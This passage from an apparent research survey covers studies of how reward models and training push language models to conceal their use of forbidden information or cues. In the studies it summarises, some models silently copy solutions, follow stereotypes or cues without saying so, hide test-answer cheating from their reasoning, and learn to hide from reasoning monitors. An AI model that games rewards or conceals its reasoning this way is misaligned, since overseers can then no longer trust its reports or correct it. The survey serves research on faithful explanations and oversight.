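| Uses it and doesn't mention it | 9 | 9 − 4 = 5 |

The bank's model will therefore tend to learn to use the postcode without mentioning it in the letters. This can happen without any intention to deceive. The bank meant the penalty to discourage the use of postcodes, but the penalty only discourages mentioning them. If the reward model could detect when a postcode was used, ignoring the postcode would get the highest reward.

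Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, found this incentive in an existing reward model. They gave Llama 3.3 70B 200 maths problems with the solutions in the prompts and had it write three responses to each: a wrong answer, a right answer that admitted using the solution, and a right answer that didn't mention it. When the prompt said not to use the solution, the reward model gave right answers lower scores if they admitted using it. Without that instruction, right answers scored highly either way, so the reward model was penalising responses for breaking the instruction, but only if they admitted it.

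### Two tasks with forbidden information

Ferreira and colleagues then tested whether reward models make a language model conceal more. Their maths task used 254 multiple-choice algebra problems. Each prompt included a "math book" of three problems, with solutions to two of them, including the one the model had to solve. The prompt also included an instruction not to use the solutions.

The pronoun task used 315 sentences with a missing pronoun, such as one about a client who hears good things about a toolmaker's work. The model had to choose a male or female pronoun and was instructed in the prompt not to rely on stereotypes about occupations.

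The researchers used a counterfactual test to measure how much the model used the forbidden information. They replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the occupation with a neutral word such as "person". Llama 3.1 8B answered 74.8% of the maths problems correctly with the solution in the prompt and 56.7% without it, but it mentioned using the solution in only 1.6% of its explanations. It chose the stereotypical pronoun 60.3% of the time with the occupation and 55.6% without it. So the model was already breaking the instructions before any reward model was involved.

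Llama 3.3 70B judged whether each explanation contained an admission. On 100 explanations the researchers labelled by hand, it was 95% accurate for maths but only 79% for pronouns, where it often flagged admissions that weren't there. The pronoun task's admission rates are therefore probably too high.

### Choosing the best of 16 responses

Ferreira and colleagues used two publicly available reward models, with 27 billion and 8 billion parameters. The table shows the results when the larger model chose the best of 16 responses.

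| | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Maths: correct, with the solution | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Maths: correct, without the solution | 56.4% | 78.6% |
| Maths: admits using the solution | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Pronouns: stereotypical, with the occupation | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| Pronouns: stereotypical, without the occupation | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| Pronouns: admits using a stereotype | 23.3% | 30.3% |

The maths results don't clearly show an increase in concealed cheating. Accuracy rose by 18.4 points when there was a solution to copy, while admissions fell. But accuracy rose by 22.2 points when there was no solution, so much of the gain probably came from choosing better answers. The advantage of having the solution shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 points, although it had little room to grow with accuracy near 94%. The fall in admissions was also about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

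The pronoun results are stronger evidence. Selection raised the effect of the occupation on the answers from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while admissions rose by only 7 points. Most of the explanations still didn't mention a stereotype.

Ferreira and colleagues also counted an individual explanation as unfaithful if the answer was correct or stereotypical, the explanation didn't admit using the forbidden information, and the answer changed when that information was removed. By this measure, unfaithful explanations became more common in both tasks as the reward model chose from more responses. Part of that rise occurred because the researchers compared each winning response with a random response to the prompt without that information. A winner is more likely to be correct than a random response, even if neither uses the forbidden information.

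### Training on the reward model's preferences

Ferreira and colleagues also used the reward models to train the language model. They sampled ten responses to each prompt, then trained the model to favour the response that the reward model scored highest over the one it scored lowest, a method called direct preference optimisation. The table shows the share of unfaithful explanations for single answers and for the majority answer among 16 samples.

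| | Maths, single answer | Maths, majority of 16 | Pronouns, single answer | Pronouns, majority of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.8% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 14.1% |
| Trained with the smaller reward model | 25.7% | 34.0% | 13.2% | 9.8% |
| Trained with the larger reward model | 27.2% | 33.9% | 20.8% | 25.0% |

In the pronoun task, training with the larger reward model made unfaithful explanations much more common. Training with the smaller one made no real difference to their rate for single answers and reduced the rate for majority answers. One reason is that the smaller model's training made stereotypical pronouns more common even when the prompt hid the occupation (57.2% of majority answers, up from 47.4%), so fewer stereotypical answers depended on seeing the occupation. In maths, the changes for single answers were small, but both reward models raised the rate of unfaithful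 explanations for majority answers by almost 7 points.

These percentages probably overstate how often the forbidden information mattered, because answers can change for other reasons. Before training, 13.7% of the single pronoun answers counted as unfaithful, but showing the occupation made stereotypical answers only 4.8 points more common overall. So at least 8.9% of the answers must have changed away from the stereotype, which the stereotype wouldn't explain. Many of the 13.7% may also have changed only because the wording changed.

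The overall difference is a better measure of influence because changes in opposite directions cancel out. With the larger reward model, the difference rose from 4.8 to 17.6 points, while admissions stayed at about 26%. This is the study's clearest sign that training increased the use of forbidden information without increasing disclosure. In maths, the advantage of having the solution rose from 18.1 points to about 23, and admissions also rose, from 1.6% to just over 4%.

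Ferreira and colleagues repeated the experiments with a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, and found similar results. In maths, its share of unfaithful majority answers rose from 21.1% to 39.9% with either reward model.

### Penalties for admissions that break no rule

This incentive may arise even without an explicit ban. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, collected responses from models that had changed their answers because of a cue, such as a professor's opinion. When they prompted GPT-4o to act as a reward model, it tended to give higher scores to responses that didn't mention the cue's influence, although nothing had forbidden the models to use the cue.

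Chua and Evans suggest that a reward model can't tell that a cue changed the answer, so a truthful admission that it did may look like a hallucination. People may also prefer a simple argument to one that reconsiders and backtracks. The evidence is indirect, because GPT-4o stood in for the reward models that companies use.

This could help explain a difference between two DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-R1 was trained mainly with rewards for correct final answers, which neither penalise nor reward admitting that a cue influenced the answer. It described the professor's influence in 59% of the cases where that influence had changed its answer, while DeepSeek-V3, a conventional chat model, did so in 7%. However, the two models also differ in other ways.

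The same problem can arise when developers train a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning, because the model may learn to hide whatever the monitor penalises.

### Telling the reward model that the cue mattered

Ferreira and colleagues' remedy gives the reward model the information it lacks. For each response, they sample another to the same prompt with the forbidden information removed. If the answers differ in a way that suggests the forbidden information mattered, they add a sentence to the original response before the reward model scores it. In the maths task, this sentence is "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK."

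They tried two rules for when to add the sentence:

- *Any change* adds it whenever the two answers differ. It requires no knowledge of which answer is correct or stereotypical.
- *Change toward the cue* adds it only if the original answer is correct or stereotypical and the other one isn't. This rules out some irrelevant changes, but the developer has to know which answer the forbidden information favours.

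The sentence is added whether or not the explanation already admits using the information. The remedy therefore reduces the advantage of omitting that admission, as in the last column of the bank example, rather than directly rewarding honesty.

In the best-of-16 experiment with the larger reward model, the forbidden information made a difference of 15.0 points in maths and 20.9 in the pronoun task. The any-change rule closed 9% of the gap in maths and 32% in the pronoun task, while the stricter rule closed 41% and 71%. Adding the sentence to every response did little, so the benefit came from identifying which responses the reward model should penalise.

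For the models trained on the reward models' preferences, the shares of unfaithful explanations were as follows.

| Task and reward model | Ordinary training | Any change | Change toward the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, smaller: single answer | 25.7% | 24.5% | 22.8% |
| Maths, smaller: majority of 16 | 34.0% | 33.6% | 31.6% |
| Maths, larger: single answer | 27.2% | 28.3% | 23.6% |
| Maths, larger: majority of 16 | 33.9% | 35.2% | 32.5% |
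| Pronouns, smaller: single answer | 13.2% | 8.0% | 7.4% |
| Pronouns, smaller: majority of 16 | 9.8% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Pronouns, larger: single answer | 20.8% | 10.7% | 12.3% |
| Pronouns, larger: majority of 16 | 25.0% | 7.5% | 11.7% |

Both rules worked well in the pronoun task, where they brought the figures below those of the untrained model. In maths, the any-change rule had almost no effect with the smaller reward model and made the figures slightly worse with the larger one. The stricter rule helped a little, but its majority figures were still above the untrained model's 27.2%.

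The maths result may reflect how much using the forbidden information increased the reward. In the bank example, using the postcode gained only 3 points on average, so a penalty of 4 removed the incentive to use it. A penalty of 2 would not have done so, even if the reward model had detected every use. Using the solution to a maths problem greatly increases the reward when the reward model favours correct answers.

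The counterfactual test is also noisy because it uses only one extra response. Suppose the model can solve a problem by itself half the time. Even when it does so and ignores the solution in the prompt, the extra response will be wrong half the time, and the stricter rule will then misclassify the original response as cheating.

Ferreira and colleagues tested only models with 8 and 3 billion parameters, on two tasks where they knew what to remove. A bank that didn't suspect postcodes mattered wouldn't think to test them. When the researchers gave the maths-trained models 300 programming questions in the same format, the stricter rule reduced reliance on the solutions in three of four comparisons, but only by about 2 points each time, and admission rates hardly changed.

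### Training models to admit what influenced them

Other researchers have trained models to disclose influences directly. The developer still has to plant cues during training, so the method is much more useful if the model also learns to disclose influences the developer did not plant.

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples with two cues, black squares marking an answer and an earlier answer attributed to the model. When Llama had followed a cue without saying so, Claude Sonnet 4 edited the reasoning Llama had written without the cue to say that the cue had changed the answer. This avoided training on reasoning that the cue had already distorted, as happened in Zaman and Srivastava's example of the coin on a sea of mercury.

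Turpin and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for choosing wrong answers that cues pointed to. The table gives the results for the five of the seven cues that had not been in the fine-tuning examples.

| Preparation | Admissions before reinforcement learning | Admissions after it | Responses that followed a cue silently, after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
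| Training to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Training to admit cues | 43% | 94% | 6% |

The reward depended only on the final answer, so the rise from 43% to 94% didn't come directly from rewarding admissions. Turpin and colleagues suggest that if a model already discusses cues openly, it can more easily learn to exploit them through open reasoning. The model had seen the five cues during reinforcement learning, but in a further experiment the gains also carried over well to three cues left out of both stages.

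By the end, all three versions followed the cues more than 99% of the time, so the training made cheating visible without preventing it. It's unclear whether the admissions would persist under a reward model that penalises them, and Ferreira and colleagues warn that later training could undo such gains.

Hase and Potts used their prediction test as the training reward. When the second model failed to predict from the first model's reasoning what the first would answer without the cue, the first model rewrote its reasoning. In one example, gpt-oss-120b was asked whether eating a husband's last doughnut was wrong, and the cue was the user's opinion that it wasn't. Before training, the model mentioned the user's opinion and gave the same answer as the user, but didn't say that the opinion had influenced it. After training, it wrote that eating the doughnut was wrong, then added, "I will adjust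 my response to align with your perspective."

The experiments used six cues for training and another six for testing. On the new cues, Qwen3-235B's G-mean, which combines detecting influential cues and clearing harmless ones, rose from 35% to 70%. With gpt-oss-120b, training on rewritten reasoning reached 81% on new cues, while reinforcement learning without rewriting levelled off at around 67%. Rewriting gives the model an example of a faithful explanation even if the model would rarely produce one by chance.

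The gains hardly extended to cues against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect, for which the G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%. Hase and Potts also trained models on ordinary related questions instead of cues, which raised prediction accuracy by about 2 points at most, and they found no transfer between the two kinds of training. A model that has learned to mention deferring to a professor may therefore still omit other influences from its explanations.

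### Rewarding a mention only when it is true

Rewarding a model only for admitting that a cue changed its answer could teach it to credit every cue. To guard against this, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, gave an explanation a reward of 1 if it mentioned an inserted cue that had changed the answer or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. Half of the cues in their data had changed the answer, so a model that always mentioned the cue would average only 0.5.

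Some cues were a single inserted word. For example, adding "secretly" to a sentence about Jordan staying late to finish a colleague's report might change a model's answer from Jordan being helpful to Jordan wanting credit. Other cues were opinions, such as a teacher's belief about the answer. Cheah and colleagues measured faithfulness as the correlation between whether a cue affected the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it.

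For inserted words, training raised the correlation to 0.536 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 in Qwen3-8B. For opinions, the reported correlations are 0.664 and 0.607. One of these pairs may be a copying error, because the paper gives the same two figures for a different method, which trained the models to answer yes or no when asked if a cue had mattered. Those models still usually failed to mention the cue when they explained their answers, so recognising an influence and disclosing it seem to need separate training.

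The gains carried over to new datasets, where the highest correlation was 0.691, but barely to a different kind of cue. Llama trained on inserted words reached a correlation of 0.178 on opinions. Training on opinions didn't help with inserted words, and Qwen showed no similar transfer in either direction.

Cheah and colleagues tested each model before training to determine which cues mattered. Training may have changed how the model responded to the cues, in which case the reward was based on outdated results. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they didn't mention the cue. Shorter explanations are less likely to include a false mention but could leave out other reasons.

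Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tested much simpler explanations. They hid each word of a text in turn to find the one that most affected the model's classification, then trained the model to name that word. When a 13-billion-parameter model classified the sentiment of short messages, hiding the word it named changed its answer 14.0% of the time before training and 25.5% after. Hiding the words chosen for the training data changed the answer only about 30% of the time, since a single word often doesn't decide it. The one-word explanations also became somewhat more faithful on two tasks not used in training. Two other styles of explanation, which required the model to rewrite the text, did not reliably improve on new tasks.

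### Training without planted cues

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, changed how the model learns without changing the reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the prompt, the reasoning and the answer can all contribute directly to updates to the model's parameters. Their most successful method lets only the reasoning contribute directly. The aim is to make the model rely on its written reasoning instead of taking a shortcut from the prompt to the answer. The method doesn't use a judge, so the model can't learn to exploit one.

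They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems without hints, then tested it on problems with wrong hints. The model trained with the new method was no less likely to follow the hints than the one trained the ordinary way. As ordinary training went on, the model's reasoning revealed the hint's influence less and less often. Under the new method, the reasoning continued to reveal it, in about 90% of cases by the looser of two measures. Both methods gave about the same accuracy on problems without hints.

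In another experiment, models repaired faulty programs and learned to cheat by storing the answers to the visible tests. After ordinary training, the cheating was almost never visible in their reasoning, but the new method made it visible much more often. The models still cheated. These experiments used models with at most 12 billion parameters. The maths result is encouraging because the developers didn't need to anticipate the hint during training, which Ferreira and colleagues' remedy would require.
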